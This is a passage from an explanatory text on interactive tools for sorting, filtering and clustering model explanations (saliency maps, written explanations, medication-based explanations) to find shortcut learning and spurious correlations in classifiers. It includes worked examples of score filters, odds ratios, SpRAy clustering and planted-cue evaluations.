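Boggust and colleagues built image and text prototypes that show each instance as a card. The card contains the photograph or review, with the annotated features in yellow and the salient features in orange. The three scores appear beside it, along with the correct label in grey and the prediction in green if it is right or red if it is wrong. People can sort and filter the cards by score, case, label and prediction.

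The colours let a viewer check the score at a glance. If orange and yellow do not overlap, the viewer can also see where the orange is, which the score alone does not show, and check whether neighbouring cards have the same thing in that spot.

Filtering by case also changed how a user judged the model. The dermatologist in the skin lesion study was willing to tolerate a few images where the model had relied on something outside the lesion, but after seeing how many there were, said, "I would discard the model." That is a reasonable reaction to a large group, but the number of images shown depends on the cut-off and the size of the collection. A user who sees a long page of bad examples without knowing both could mistake a rare fault for a common one.

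### Starting from a region instead of a score

In the reverse query, a person marks part of a photograph and gets the classes whose saliency maps best fit the marked area. This can reveal associations that an analyst would not have thought to filter for.

Boggust and colleagues tried it on a photograph of an otterhound. When they marked the dog's face and body, the three best matches were other breeds: leonberg, Great Pyrenees and malamute. Marking only the head or only the snout also returned only dog breeds, which suggests that the model associates even a black nose with dogs. When they marked a stone wall in the background, the results were "cliff", "cliff dwelling" and "promontory", although ImageNet's labels describe objects in the foreground.

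A match means that the score for that class is sensitive to the marked pixels, not that the model would give that class as its answer, and in this example "otterhound" was never among the top three. The software returns a top three for any region, even if none of the maps fits it well, so the match scores matter as well as the order.

The results are most useful for suggesting searches of the whole collection. For instance, an analyst could follow up the link between hands and "cleaver" by filtering for photographs with a "cleaver" prediction and low Saliency Coverage. If hands often appear among the salient regions, the association found in one photograph is probably more general.

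### Sorting one column or filtering on several

Sorting is the simplest control. It needs no cut-off and hides nothing, so an instance that would narrowly miss a filter's cut-off still appears just below the ones that would meet it. Hossain and colleagues compared ExCritique, their tool for written explanations, with a spreadsheet-style interface that offered sorting but no interactive filtering. Several people using the spreadsheet sorted a score column and opened the examples in order.

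Sorting works when the interesting cases are at one end of the list, but often they are in the middle. The explanation that wrongly placed a photograph at noon had middling scores for both Visual Fidelity and Contrastiveness, so it would be far from either end of a sorted list unless most other scores were unusually high or low. If 3,000 of 10,000 explanations had lower Visual Fidelity scores, a person starting from the lowest would have to read all 3,000 before reaching it.

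ExCritique solves this with brushing, where a person selects a range on a chart of each score's distribution, for example from 0.45 to 0.55. The other views show only the explanations within that range. One participant valued this for finding examples in the middle of a distribution.

Sorting is also a poor way to find combinations of scores. Suppose an analyst wants explanations in the top tenth for Contrastiveness and the bottom tenth for Concept Attribution. If the two scores are unrelated, about 100 of 10,000 explanations qualify. Sorting by Contrastiveness scatters those 100 among the first 1,000, and a second sort by Concept Attribution only reorders explanations that tie on the first. Two filters show only those 100. A participant looking for this combination isolated it in ExCritique "with two clicks" but found scrolling through the spreadsheet tedious.

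Hossain and colleagues give an example of a complete search. They first keep only wrong predictions, then select scores of 0.20 to 0.50 for Concept Attribution, 0.55 to 0.75 for Visual Fidelity and 0.80 to 1.00 for Contrastiveness, which leaves 11 explanations. One is for a question about which of two pictured solutions has the higher concentration of green particles. Solution A has more particles in the same volume, but the model answers that the concentrations are equal, and its explanation supports that answer.

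This explanation scores 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00, exactly the upper limits of the three ranges. Ending the first range at 0.49 would have excluded it. Concept Attribution and Visual Fidelity are usually fractions with small denominators, so many explanations share values such as 0.50 and 0.75, and a tiny movement of a brush can add or remove many of them at once. One participant asked for more precise numerical controls, and typing in the limits would make such accidental changes easier to avoid.

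### Preset filters

Presets save people from having to work out which combinations are worth trying. The eight Shared Interest cases serve this purpose, as do ExCritique's five presets: strong on all three scores, weak on all three, "visually faithful, weak contrast", "contrastive, visually unsupported" and "concept rich, visually unsupported". The last finds explanations that mention the relevant things in the picture but make claims about them that the picture does not support.

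People who rely on presets may also be less likely to look for combinations the presets omit. Three scores that can each be high or low make eight combinations, and judging by their names, the five presets cover seven. The missing one is low Concept Attribution with high Visual Fidelity and high Contrastiveness, meaning the explanation is accurate and favours its answer but leaves out facts needed to answer the question. The explanation about the green particles comes close to this, and finding it required setting ranges manually.

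Presets are therefore a good starting point for people new to the scores. Another participant wanted examples of what a score of 0.5 or near zero means, and a preset lets that person begin without first choosing a score range. An interface that shows each preset's ranges and lets people adjust them would keep this advantage without restricting the search.

### Grids, tables and maps

The best layout depends on what the analyst needs to compare. A grid of cards suits images because a person can notice snow in a dozen photographs without reading anything. A table with one column per score is better for comparing several numbers across instances. Tables also suit short texts, but they shrink photographs to thumbnails or leave them out.

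A two-dimensional map places similar instances close together. In ExCritique, each point is one question about an image. A language model turns the visual concepts listed for that image into a vector, and a method called UMAP arranges the vectors on a plane. People can colour the points by any of the three scores to find patches of low scores, which suggest that explanations are poor for a particular subject, such as animals or diagrams.

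If a fault is unrelated to subject, the bad explanations would be spread over the whole map instead of forming a patch. For example, a model that misjudges quantities could give bad explanations involving solutions, fruit and traffic. Some participants also found the map cluttered and had difficulty pointing at individual dots.

Distances between clusters on maps made with UMAP or a similar method, t-SNE, also often differ from those in the original data. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 papers and found that researchers frequently use these maps to study how clusters relate anyway. An analyst can use a map to find a group worth examining, but two groups that are close together on it don't necessarily share a cause.

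Some tools arrange images in a grid by moving each one from its place on a map to the nearest free cell. This prevents overlap but distorts the arrangement further. In tests on 12 sets of images, *DendroMap* (2022) found that a t-SNE map always preserved more of each image's nearest neighbours than the grid made from it.

### Linked views in the Language Interpretability Tool

No layout does everything, so many tools show several linked views, and selecting instances in one updates the others. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes one such browser-based tool, LIT. It includes a table of instances, a map, charts of numerical values, a table of performance measures and a confusion matrix, which counts how often each label received each prediction.

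The *UI Guide* from PAIR, the Google research group that maintains LIT, describes the tool's controls. People can sort the table by any column and filter it by text, by a pattern of characters or by a range of numbers. Predictions can be columns too, but the table hides them by default to reduce clutter. Clicking a cell in the confusion matrix selects every instance in it, such as all the huskies that the model classified as wolves. People can also select points on the map or a chart by drawing a loop around them. They can save any selection as a named slice and return to it later.

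LIT handles explanations differently from the other two tools. It shows performance measures for the whole selection, but saliency maps for only one instance at a time. Someone who selects 500 wrong answers can see their labels together, but has to step through the explanations one by one. LIT's own features therefore help people choose which explanations to read, but don't let them search the explanations themselves. A team could compute a score such as Saliency Coverage outside LIT, load it as another numerical column, and then use the existing sorting and range filters on it.

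The tool has since become the Learning Interpretability Tool and now handles images and tabular data as well as text. PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, the project's repository page, describes it as a research project under active development by a small team. New releases have been slow, however. Version 1.3.1, dated 20 December 2024 in Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024), was still the listed release in November 2026. Version 1.3, from October 2024, added tools for examining the prompts of large language models such as Gemini and Llama, according to the release notes in *Learning Interpretability Tool* (2024). Size may also be a constraint, since Tenney and colleagues reported in 2020 that the interface could handle only about 10,000 examples at once.

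### Counts and base rates

People need to see how many instances remain after filtering to judge what they are looking at. LIT's toolbar shows how many instances are loaded and how many are selected. Its metrics table shows performance on the selection next to performance on the whole dataset, so a person can see whether 80 percent accuracy on the selection is unusually low.

Even a clear result can be misleading when the selection is small. Tenney and colleagues searched a set of film reviews for the word "not" and found 56, all of which the model had classified correctly. A model that gets 5 percent of such reviews wrong would still have about a 6 percent chance of getting all 56 right. Tenney and colleagues went on to examine individual reviews despite the perfect score.

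Breaking a selection into smaller groups can also reveal a difference that an overall figure hides. In another example, a model had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. When the pronoun referred to a worker in a male-dominated occupation, the model was right 83 percent of the time for male pronouns and 37.5 percent for female ones. LIT can produce such comparisons automatically for any recorded feature, but not for a property that nobody has recorded, such as snow in the background.

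Some figures become meaningless after filtering. If an analyst selects photographs with the label "wolf" and the prediction "wolf", accuracy in that selection is 100 percent by definition. The analyst has to remove the prediction filter to find out whether the model does worse on wolves without snow.

Counts can also help people make estimates. *DendroMap* describes a layout of nested rectangles that shows the number of images and the accuracy for each group. Twenty people compared it with a t-SNE grid and found these figures useful for estimates such as the share of cars that were red. Charts inside filter controls can similarly show how many instances lie in a range before anyone selects it. The evidence that such charts lead to more discoveries is indirect. Willett, Heer and Agrawala (2007) found in *Scented Widgets* that people exploring unfamiliar data made up to twice as many unique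 discoveries with embedded charts, but those charts showed where other people had looked, not how the data were distributed.

### A search through 10,000 photographs

Suppose a team has 10,000 photographs of wolves, huskies and other animals, and wants to know whether its classifier recognises wolves for the wrong reasons. All the numbers here are invented. The team applies six filters in turn:

| Filter | Photographs left | What the filter could hide |
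|---|---|---|
| Somebody has drawn a box around the animal | 8,000 | Faults that occur only in photographs without boxes |
| The label is "wolf" | 2,000 | Huskies on snow that the model calls wolves |
| The prediction is "wolf" | 1,800 | Wolves on grass that the model calls huskies |
| Saliency Coverage is at most 0.2 | 150 | Photographs where the model uses both the wolf and the snow |
| The wolf fills at least a tenth of the picture | 90 | Distant wolves in wide, snowy landscapes |
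| The model's confidence is at least 0.9 | 36 | Weaker cases of the same fault |

Reading 36 photographs at half a minute each takes 18 minutes. The second and third filters remove the errors caused by a reliance on snow, which are the most obvious evidence of it. The team accepts this because it is looking for right answers with bad reasons, but it should save those errors as a separate slice and look at them next.

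The fourth filter also works unevenly. Close-ups get a high Saliency Coverage by chance, so they rarely fall below 0.2 even when the saliency isn't concentrated on the animal. The fifth filter addresses the opposite problem, that tiny wolves get low scores by chance. Using the corrected Saliency Coverage from the previous section would reduce both effects and might make the fifth filter unnecessary.

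The order of the filters affects the count after each step but not the final list. A small drop late in the sequence can make a filter seem to have little effect. The team can see what one filter removes from the result by switching off only that filter. Without the size filter, the list grows from 36 to 61 photographs. The 25 extra photographs all show small wolves, and a quick look at them would show whether the filter had removed the team's best examples.

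Suppose 27 of the 36 photographs have snow in the salient region. Wolves often appear in snow, so the team needs a comparison group. It keeps the other five filters, switches the fourth to Saliency Coverage above 0.2, and draws 36 photographs at random from the result. It then counts the photographs in each group that have snow anywhere in the picture. If the counts are 30 in the original list and 12 in the comparison group, snow is much more common when the salient region is mostly outside the wolf, and the team has reason to test whether the model relies on it. If the counts are 30 and 29, most of the wolves in both groups are in snow. The maps may still indicate that the model relies on snow, but the team will need photographs of wolves without snow to find out.

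## Grouping explanations when there are no annotations

The first filter in that search removed 2,000 photographs because nobody had drawn a box around the animal. Even without boxes, software can group similar explanations, and a person can look at each group to work out what its explanations share. That person also has to judge whether the shared reason is a good one, because there is no annotation to compare it with.

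### Identical sets of features

The simplest rule is to group instances whose explanations contain exactly the same features. Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues built a tool on this rule with a doctor and a machine learning expert from a New York hospital (*A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*, 2017). The hospital wanted to predict early which emergency patients it would admit, because preparing a bed took about two hours. The model's only inputs were the medicines each patient had received.

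To explain a prediction, the software removes medicines from the patient's record one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal changes the model's score most, until the prediction flips. The removed medicines are the explanation. Suppose a patient has received vancomycin, ibuprofen and saline. The score for admission is 0.70, and the model predicts admission when the score is above 0.53. If the score falls to 0.30 without vancomycin but stays near 0.70 without either of the others, the explanation is vancomycin alone. This method aims for the smallest set that flips the prediction but doesn't guarantee finding it. If no removal flips the prediction, the whole record becomes the explanation.

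The tool then lists the groups, one per row, with the number of patients and the number of right and wrong predictions. People can search for a medicine, hide small groups, and sort by size or by odds ratio, which compares the actual outcomes in the group with those of all the other patients:

odds ratio = (admitted / not admitted, in the group) / (admitted / not admitted, among the rest)

For example, vancomycin alone explained the predictions for 185 patients, of whom the hospital admitted 136 and sent 49 home. Of the other 2,016 patients on the list, it admitted 488 and did not admit 1,528. The odds ratio is (136/49) / (488/1,528) = 2.78/0.32, or about 8.7. To get a 95 percent confidence interval, the tool multiplies and divides this ratio by exp(1.96 × √(1/136 + 1/49 + 1/488 + 1/1,528)), or 1.41, giving 6.2 to 12.2. For saline alone, with 99 of 313 patients admitted, the odds ratio is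 1.2 and the interval runs from 0.9 to 1.6. The tool draws it in red because the interval includes 1, the value for a group with the same odds of admission as the rest.

People can also sort by uncertainty, which is −|log(odds ratio)| and is highest when the odds ratio is 1. This puts first the groups whose medicines are only weakly associated with the outcome. These aren't necessarily the groups with the most errors, because the odds ratio doesn't involve the predictions. If the model predicted admission for a group of patients who nearly all went home, the odds ratio would be far from 1 and nearly every prediction would be wrong. An analyst therefore also needs the model's accuracy for each group. The model predicted admission for all 185 vancomycin patients and was right 74 percent of the time. It predicted that all 231 patients in the ibuprofen group would go home and was right 94 percent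 of the time.

### What the groups revealed at the hospital

Sorting by uncertainty brought up 25 patients whose explanation was a pair of medicines for asthma and similar lung diseases. The hospital had admitted 7 of them, or 28 percent, the same rate as for patients overall. Krause and colleagues found no other medicines in the 25 records, so no model could have used the medicines to predict which of these patients would be admitted. Another uncertain group had received a contrast agent before a scan. The order showed that a doctor wanted a scan but not what the scan found. In both cases, the data lacked necessary information, and training a better model on the same inputs wouldn't have fixed that.

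The team therefore collected a larger dataset of 154,580 patients that also included diagnoses. They first trained a model on the medicines alone. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random admitted patient above a random patient who went home, was 0.68 on test data, compared with 0.80 for the original model. The list of groups showed that about half the test patients were in a single group with no recorded medicines, yet the hospital had admitted more than 11,000 of them, which suggests that the records were incomplete. Without such patients, the AUC returned to 0.80.

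Adding the diagnoses raised the AUC to 0.88, but almost every explanation now consisted of diagnoses. Doctors decide whether to admit a patient at about the time they make the final diagnosis, so the model was mostly detecting a decision they were already making. Krause and colleagues concluded that the model that used only medicines was more useful in practice, despite its lower AUC.

Exact matching suits data like this, where each input is a short list of named items. It does not work for photographs, because two heatmaps almost never highlight the same pixels. It can also separate similar cases. For example, it treats an anti-nausea drug with saline and the same drug alone as different explanations. After Krause and colleagues hid groups of 20 patients or fewer, the list covered only 2,201 of the 4,784 test patients, and a rare fault could easily have been among the patients left out.

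### Clustering heatmaps

Images need a rule that groups explanations when they are similar but not identical. Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, is the method that Lapuschkin and colleagues used to find the aeroplane fault they had missed by hand. It works through one class at a time:

1. Compute a heatmap for every photograph in the class. The usual method is layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the class score and passes it back through the network. At each layer, every unit divides its share among the units that fed into it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed.
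2. Shrink each heatmap to a coarse grid by adding up the relevance in each cell.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others that are most similar to it.
4. Use the pattern of links to estimate how many clusters there are.
5. Assign each heatmap to a cluster and draw all of them on a two-dimensional map.

Step 4 uses the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix computed from the links. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. For example, if three heatmaps highlight a horse, three highlight a copyright notice, and each is linked only to the other two of its kind, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The two zeros indicate two groups. If all six were linked to each other, there would be one eigenvalue of 0 and five of 1.2, indicating one group. Real groups usually have a few links between them, which raises some of the zeros slightly,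 so the analyst looks for a gap between the very small eigenvalues and the rest.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives an example. Half of the handwritten zeros in a dataset were red and all the other digits were white. The heatmaps for the zeros formed two clusters, one where the network relied on the colour and one where it relied on the shape.

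*Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) describes ViRelAy, a browser-based viewer for such clusters. The centre of the screen shows a map on which each point is a photograph, coloured by cluster. Beside it are a chart of the eigenvalues and a list of the clusters with their sizes. When users select points, the photographs appear below, and they can switch between the originals, the heatmaps, and the heatmaps overlaid on the originals. They can also change the clustering or the type of map, and share a selection as a link.

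Anders and colleagues demonstrate the viewer on the horse classifier from the first section. The map for the class "bird" is one even cloud, but the map for "horse" has several small clusters away from the main one. The photographs in one small cluster all have the same copyright notice, and some of their heatmaps mark parts of the horse as evidence against "horse". The other small clusters have the same problem with different notices. They knew about this fault beforehand, so the example doesn't test whether someone unaware of it would find it. But it illustrates their advice to open small, isolated clusters first, since these may come from a shortcut that works for only a few training images.

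### Searching a thousand classes

ImageNet has too many classes for anyone to study a chart of eigenvalues for each. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber et al., 2020) extends SpRAy to rank the classes automatically. For each class, the method divides the heatmaps into clusters in several ways and measures how far apart the clusters are relative to the spread within them. The average of these measurements is the class's separability score. A high score means the model's explanations for the class fall into clearly different types, so the class is worth inspecting early.

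To check the ranking, they looked by hand for suspicious features in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, a higher score was a strong sign of a suspicious feature. In the other two sets, the score predicted suspicious features little better than chance, and a few of the lowest-ranked classes had them. An analyst can therefore use the ranking to decide where to start, but not to show that a class is free of faults.

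Several of the clusters would be hard to notice by looking at randomly chosen heatmaps. In the class "garbage truck", one cluster consisted of photographs with the same watermark. In the class "stole", a kind of shawl, the heatmaps in one cluster highlighted the heads of mannequins. "Laptop" ranked highest because of a large cluster of almost identical computer-generated pictures of the same laptop lid from the same angle.

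Clusters that stand out are not always faults. In the "swimming trunks" class, the two most distinct clusters were valid pictures of swimming trunks. The third showed men's bare upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but should not be enough for the model to choose that label. A person had to look at all three clusters to tell which were valid. A highlighted feature can also affect accuracy less than it seems to. Adding the garbage truck watermark to every test photograph barely changed the model's accuracy, while adding a jigsaw pattern that the model associated with "jigsaw puzzle" made its accuracy collapse.

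Anders and colleagues also measured what SpRAy misses, using faults they had created. They trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, and for each network they coloured a fifth of the examples of one digit. The separability score was clearly higher for six of the ten. For the network trained with coloured eights, the score was close to zero, even though the network often mistook other digits in that colour for eights.

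### Weighting what the network detects

A heatmap records where the evidence is but not what it is. Xuan, Ono and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionScanner*, combine the two. In its last layers, an image network divides the picture into a coarse grid and computes a list of numbers for each cell, which describes what it has detected there. Call this list Fᵢⱼ for the cell in row i and column j. Grad-CAM supplies a weight Wᵢⱼ for how much each cell mattered to the prediction, and the weights add up to 1. The picture's attribution-weighted feature vector is

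F_W = sum of Wᵢⱼ × Fᵢⱼ over all cells

Suppose a picture has two cells and the network computes two numbers for each, one for snow and one for fur. The first cell is all snow, (1, 0), and the second is all fur, (0, 1). If the prediction relied mostly on the snow, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the vector is (0.9, 0.1), and if it relied mostly on the fur, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it is (0.2, 0.8). A plain average would be (0.5, 0.5) in both cases and would hide the difference.

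The software places the vectors on a two-dimensional map with UMAP and divides the map into clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. Like *Domino*, it deliberately makes many small clusters. It increases the number of clusters until the average cosine similarity between each cluster's vectors and its centre reaches a threshold, which is 0.8 by default. Xuan and colleagues used about 50 clusters in each of their two case studies.

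The interface displays the clusters as a mosaic. Each tile has the shape of its cluster on the map and contains a synthetic picture, which the software produces by adjusting pixels until the network's response resembles the cluster's average vector. A tile might show grey hair, feathers or just a texture. Clicking a tile opens the cluster's photographs and their heatmaps. A table beside the mosaic lists each cluster's accuracy and the model's average confidence. Xuan and colleagues suggest looking for clusters with high accuracy but heatmaps in the wrong place, which may indicate a spurious correlation, and for clusters with low accuracy but heatmaps in the right place, which may indicate wrong labels.

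### Spreading one label to other clusters

Once a person has judged a cluster, the software estimates which others have the same problem. The person marks the cluster as "core", meaning that the model relies on the right features, or "spurious". The software links the photographs on the map, with weights that shrink with distance: w = exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two photographs and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. At a distance of σ the weight is 0.61, and at 3σ it is only 0.01. The software then repeats this update until the scores settle:

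new score = α × (weighted average of the neighbours' scores) + (1 − α) × (the person's label, if there is one)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the neighbours get. For example, if an unlabelled photograph has only two neighbours, one marked spurious and one marked core, and its link to the spurious one is three times as strong, it ends up with a 0.75 probability of being spurious. People can sort the clusters by this probability, check the highest ones, and correct any that are wrong.

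This assumes that spurious clusters are near each other on the map and far from core ones. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail when there are many classes. In ImageNet, a cluster of huskies and a cluster of penguins may be far apart even though the model relies on the animal in both. The distances also come from UMAP, which can distort how clusters relate to each other, as the previous section explained.

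Their first case study used a classifier that was 98 percent accurate at telling grey hair from other hair in photographs of celebrities. Experts found clusters where it relied on the mouth, the eyes or the background, and others where the labels were wrong. The second used a standard benchmark in which 95 percent of the waterbirds in the training pictures have water behind them and 95 percent of the landbirds have land. The experts found clusters where the classifier relied on each type of background, though they already knew it was probably biased in this way.

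Xuan and colleagues then added random noise to the highlighted regions of the spurious clusters and retrained the models. The bird classifier's accuracy rose from 85.7 to 89.6 percent using only the clusters the experts had marked, and to 90.4 percent using the spread labels as well. The hair classifier's accuracy hardly changed, but both models relied more on the relevant parts of the picture after retraining. This is good evidence that the labels were useful for retraining, but the comparison didn't include labels people had made without the tool, so it can't show how much the mosaic helped.

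The ten experts who tried the tool had no part in building it. Eight strongly agreed that it helps to validate models, and all said they would like to use it again. They were less sure about the synthetic pictures, and two were neutral or somewhat disagreed when asked whether these alone were enough to understand a cluster. The answers show that the experts liked the tool, but nobody used a second tool for comparison, so it is unclear whether this one helped them find more faults in models than another would.

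### Written descriptions of clusters

People still have to work out what the pictures in a cluster have in common. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to draft the answer. It is built for object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find. A detector can err by reporting a car that isn't there or by missing one that is.

VISLIX clusters an object detector's errors by image content rather than by explanations of the detector. For each error, it crops the image to the bounding box and again to a region twice the size. A separate image model, BLIP-2, converts both crops to numbers, which VISLIX uses to cluster the errors. The clustering method, HDBSCAN, finds dense groups and treats isolated errors as noise. VISLIX then adds nearby correct detections to each cluster to estimate precision, the share of reported objects that are real, and recall, the share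 of real objects that the detector finds.

To describe an error, a vision-language model answers set questions about the crops, such as what the main object is and whether something blocks the view. GPT-3.5 uses the answers to generate up to ten further questions, then writes a short account of what probably went wrong. Finally, it summarises the most typical accounts in each cluster. For one cluster of a car detector's errors, the summary attributed the errors to trucks and aeroplanes at airports, which were mistaken for cars or hid them from view. These descriptions are informed guesses by other models, which receive the picture and the type of error but no information about how the detector works.

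People can edit the descriptions and define their own slices by selecting an area of the map or typing a description. One expert selected a dense area that the software had not marked as a cluster and found many errors involving people and horses. Another searched for cars in snow and got a slice with a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27. The slice contained 5 false reports and 8 missed cars, which implies only 3 correct detections. The search returned only errors, and the expert chose how closely they had to match. Correct detections were added afterwards if they were similar enough. The low figures are therefore a reason to collect more pictures of cars in snow, but they don't yet show that snow causes the errors.

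Six engineers and researchers who work on driver assistance tried VISLIX. They found it easy to use, but two said that its descriptions could be superficial. Some descriptions were also wrong. According to one, a dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog, when the more likely problem was that these objects hid part of the dog. Most of the descriptions of individual errors in that cluster were sound, so the language model seems to have made the mistake when it combined them. Newer models may do better, and Yan and colleagues designed VISLIX so that developers can replace the models it uses.

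They also retrained a person detector on pictures similar to eight slices that the experts had saved. Its mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, rose from 0.754 to between 0.785 and 0.788, depending on how they chose the pictures. The same amount of extra training on the original data lowered it to 0.727, which makes it more likely that the choice of pictures caused the improvement.

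When Yan and colleagues applied both tools to the bird classifier, AttributionScanner found seven problematic slices, mostly related to backgrounds. VISLIX found five, which also involved particular species, scene types and wrong labels. This difference is consistent with how the tools cluster, since AttributionScanner groups pictures by what the classifier relied on, while VISLIX groups errors by another model's representation of them.

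### Choosing a few representative explanations

A person with time for only ten explanations may prefer a good selection to a map. Submodular pick, the algorithm that Ribeiro and colleagues wrote for this purpose, chooses instances by a measure of coverage. Let Wᵢⱼ be the size of feature j's weight in the explanation of instance i. The importance of a feature across the whole collection is

Iⱼ = √(W₁ⱼ + W₂ⱼ + … + Wₙⱼ)

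and the coverage of a set V of instances is

c(V) = sum of Iⱼ over every feature j that appears in at least one explanation in V

The algorithm starts with an empty set and keeps adding the instance that raises c(V) most, until the set has as many instances as the person is willing to read. This doesn't always find the best set, but the chosen set's coverage is never less than about 63 percent of the best possible.

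Suppose that six messages have these explanations, with every weight equal to 1:

| Messages | Words in the explanation | Importance of each word |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | "God", "church" | √3 = 1.73 |
| 4 and 5 | "Posting", "Host" | √2 = 1.41 |
| 6 | "Keith" | √1 = 1 |

The algorithm first picks message 1, 2 or 3, for a coverage of 3.46. Another message from that group would add nothing, so the algorithm next picks message 4 or 5, which adds 2.83. Message 6 would come third. A person who reads only the first two explanations sees a sensible reason and a suspicious one. If the two messages were chosen at random, both would come from the first group a fifth of the time.

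The square root reduces the advantage of common features, so a word in 100 explanations counts 10 times as much as a word in one, not 100 times. Even so, in a collection with hundreds of common words, the algorithm would use up ten picks long before it reached "Keith". It also ignores whether the predictions are right, though an analyst can partly fix this by running it only on the errors, or only on correct predictions for one class. It doesn't report how many other messages resemble the ones it chose. With photographs, a patch in one picture is not the same feature as a patch in another, so someone first has to decide which patches count as alike.

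### Rare faults

Suppose that 20 of 10,000 photographs have a tag that the classifier relies on. With 50 clusters, k-means puts an average of 200 photographs in each, so the 20 may make up only a tenth of one cluster. The similarity rule in AttributionScanner might not flag that cluster. If 180 photographs have a similarity of 0.88 to the centre and the other 20 have a similarity of 0.30, the average is 0.82, which passes the default threshold. Sorting the photographs in each cluster by similarity and looking at the lowest would find the 20.

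SpRAy is more likely to find such a small group if its heatmaps are nearly identical, because each heatmap links only to its closest matches and the 20 would mostly link to each other. HDBSCAN can also find small groups, but it treats any group below a minimum size as noise, so analysts should check some of the cases it labels that way.

### Cues that move around the image

SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so it works best when a cue stays in one place. If the same tag appears in different corners across the photographs, heatmaps from one corner may share no highlighted cells with heatmaps from another. The heatmaps could form four clusters, one for each corner, or join others that highlight the same areas. AttributionScanner's weighted vectors largely avoid this problem because they add up the cells without recording their positions. For the same reason, they could miss a fault that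 depends on position, such as a classifier that responds to whatever is at the edge of the picture.

*IMACS* (Schoop, Wedin and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar idea to compare two models. It cuts each picture into 16 patches, keeps the five that mattered most to the prediction, and uses a separate network to cluster patches that look alike. In the test, one flower classifier had learned from data in which half of the sunflower pictures had a watermark at a random position, and the other from clean pictures. The watermark patches formed their own cluster, with high importance for the first classifier and almost none for the second. When half the test pictures of every flower had the watermark, the first classifier was 79.6 percent accurate and the second 95.1 percent. Schoop and colleagues note that patches lose their position and surroundings, which can make a cluster hard to interpret.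 They did not test the tool with users.

### Clusters that come from the data

Similar photographs tend to produce similar heatmaps, so a cluster may only show that the collection contains many similar photographs. The laptop lids formed a cluster partly because the pictures were nearly identical. Krause and colleagues had a related problem with an earlier version of their tool, which grouped patients by the model's scores. The groups mostly reflected the structure of the data, so the team switched to grouping patients by explanations.

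One check is to cluster the original inputs in the same way and compare the results. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with a recording of a network playing *Video Pinball*. The heatmap clusters separated important phases of play more clearly than the clusters of game frames did, so the heatmaps added information about what the network was using.

For the wolf classifier, a cluster of near-identical snowfields that appears in both sets of results is weak evidence of a fault. A cluster found only among the explanations is more informative, especially if its photographs have little in common. If it contains a snowfield, a frozen lake and a wolf in front of a white wall, and the heatmaps highlight the pale background in all three, the team can test the more specific suspicion that the classifier responds to any pale background, not only to snow.

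## When explanations send the search the wrong way

Errors in explanations carry over to the rankings, filters and clusters built from them. If a saliency method highlights snow whether or not the classifier uses it, sorting can bring up snowy photographs that suggest a fault the classifier doesn't have. A method can also miss snow that the classifier uses, which leaves the relevant photographs somewhere in the middle of the list.

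### Models with a planted fault

It is hard to measure how often this happens because nobody knows exactly what an ordinary model relies on. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by training models to rely on a cue they had chosen. They used X-rays of hands from five age groups, X-rays of knees with different grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to a single class in the training data. For example, every hand X-ray from a child before puberty might carry the tag.

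To confirm that a model relied on the cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the model had placed in other classes and measured how often the answer switched to the cue's class. They counted the model as defective if the answer switched more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10 percent of the time for every cue and class.

They then compared heatmaps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. Two random images score close to 0. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity, and above 0.75 high similarity. They used three measures:

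- Known-signal detection compares the defective model's heatmaps for images with the cue to an ideal heatmap that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
- Cause for concern compares the two models' heatmaps for images without the cue. A high value is bad, because someone looking at such images would see nothing unusual about the defective model.
- False alarm compares the two models' heatmaps for images with the cue. A high value is bad, because the normal model then seems to rely on the cue as well.

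These results are for hand X-rays with two of the four saliency methods. Guided Backprop is a gradient method that passes only positive values back through the network.

| Measure | Tag, plain gradients | Tag, Guided Backprop | Blur, plain gradients | Blur, Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
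| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

None of the four methods reliably picked out the blur. All of them highlighted the tag fairly well when the model relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it when the model ignored it. On the dog photographs, plain gradients had a similarity of 0.71 to the ideal tag-only heatmap for the defective model and 0.76 for the normal one, so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence that the model used it.

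The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps don't reveal a cue that is absent from the images. But a score of 0.37 is only weak similarity, so the two models' heatmaps did differ, and the score alone doesn't show how much the heatmaps of two normal models would differ. The conclusion is still plausible because a heatmap of an untagged hand can't highlight a tag, and someone checking a real model usually has no normal version to compare it with.

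The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation. One was TCAV, in which a person collects images that share a concept, such as stripes, and software measures how sensitive a class score is to that concept inside the network. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it did poorly on the blur. When only medical concepts were tested, such as the wrist and the finger joints, TCAV showed no significant difference between the defective and normal models.

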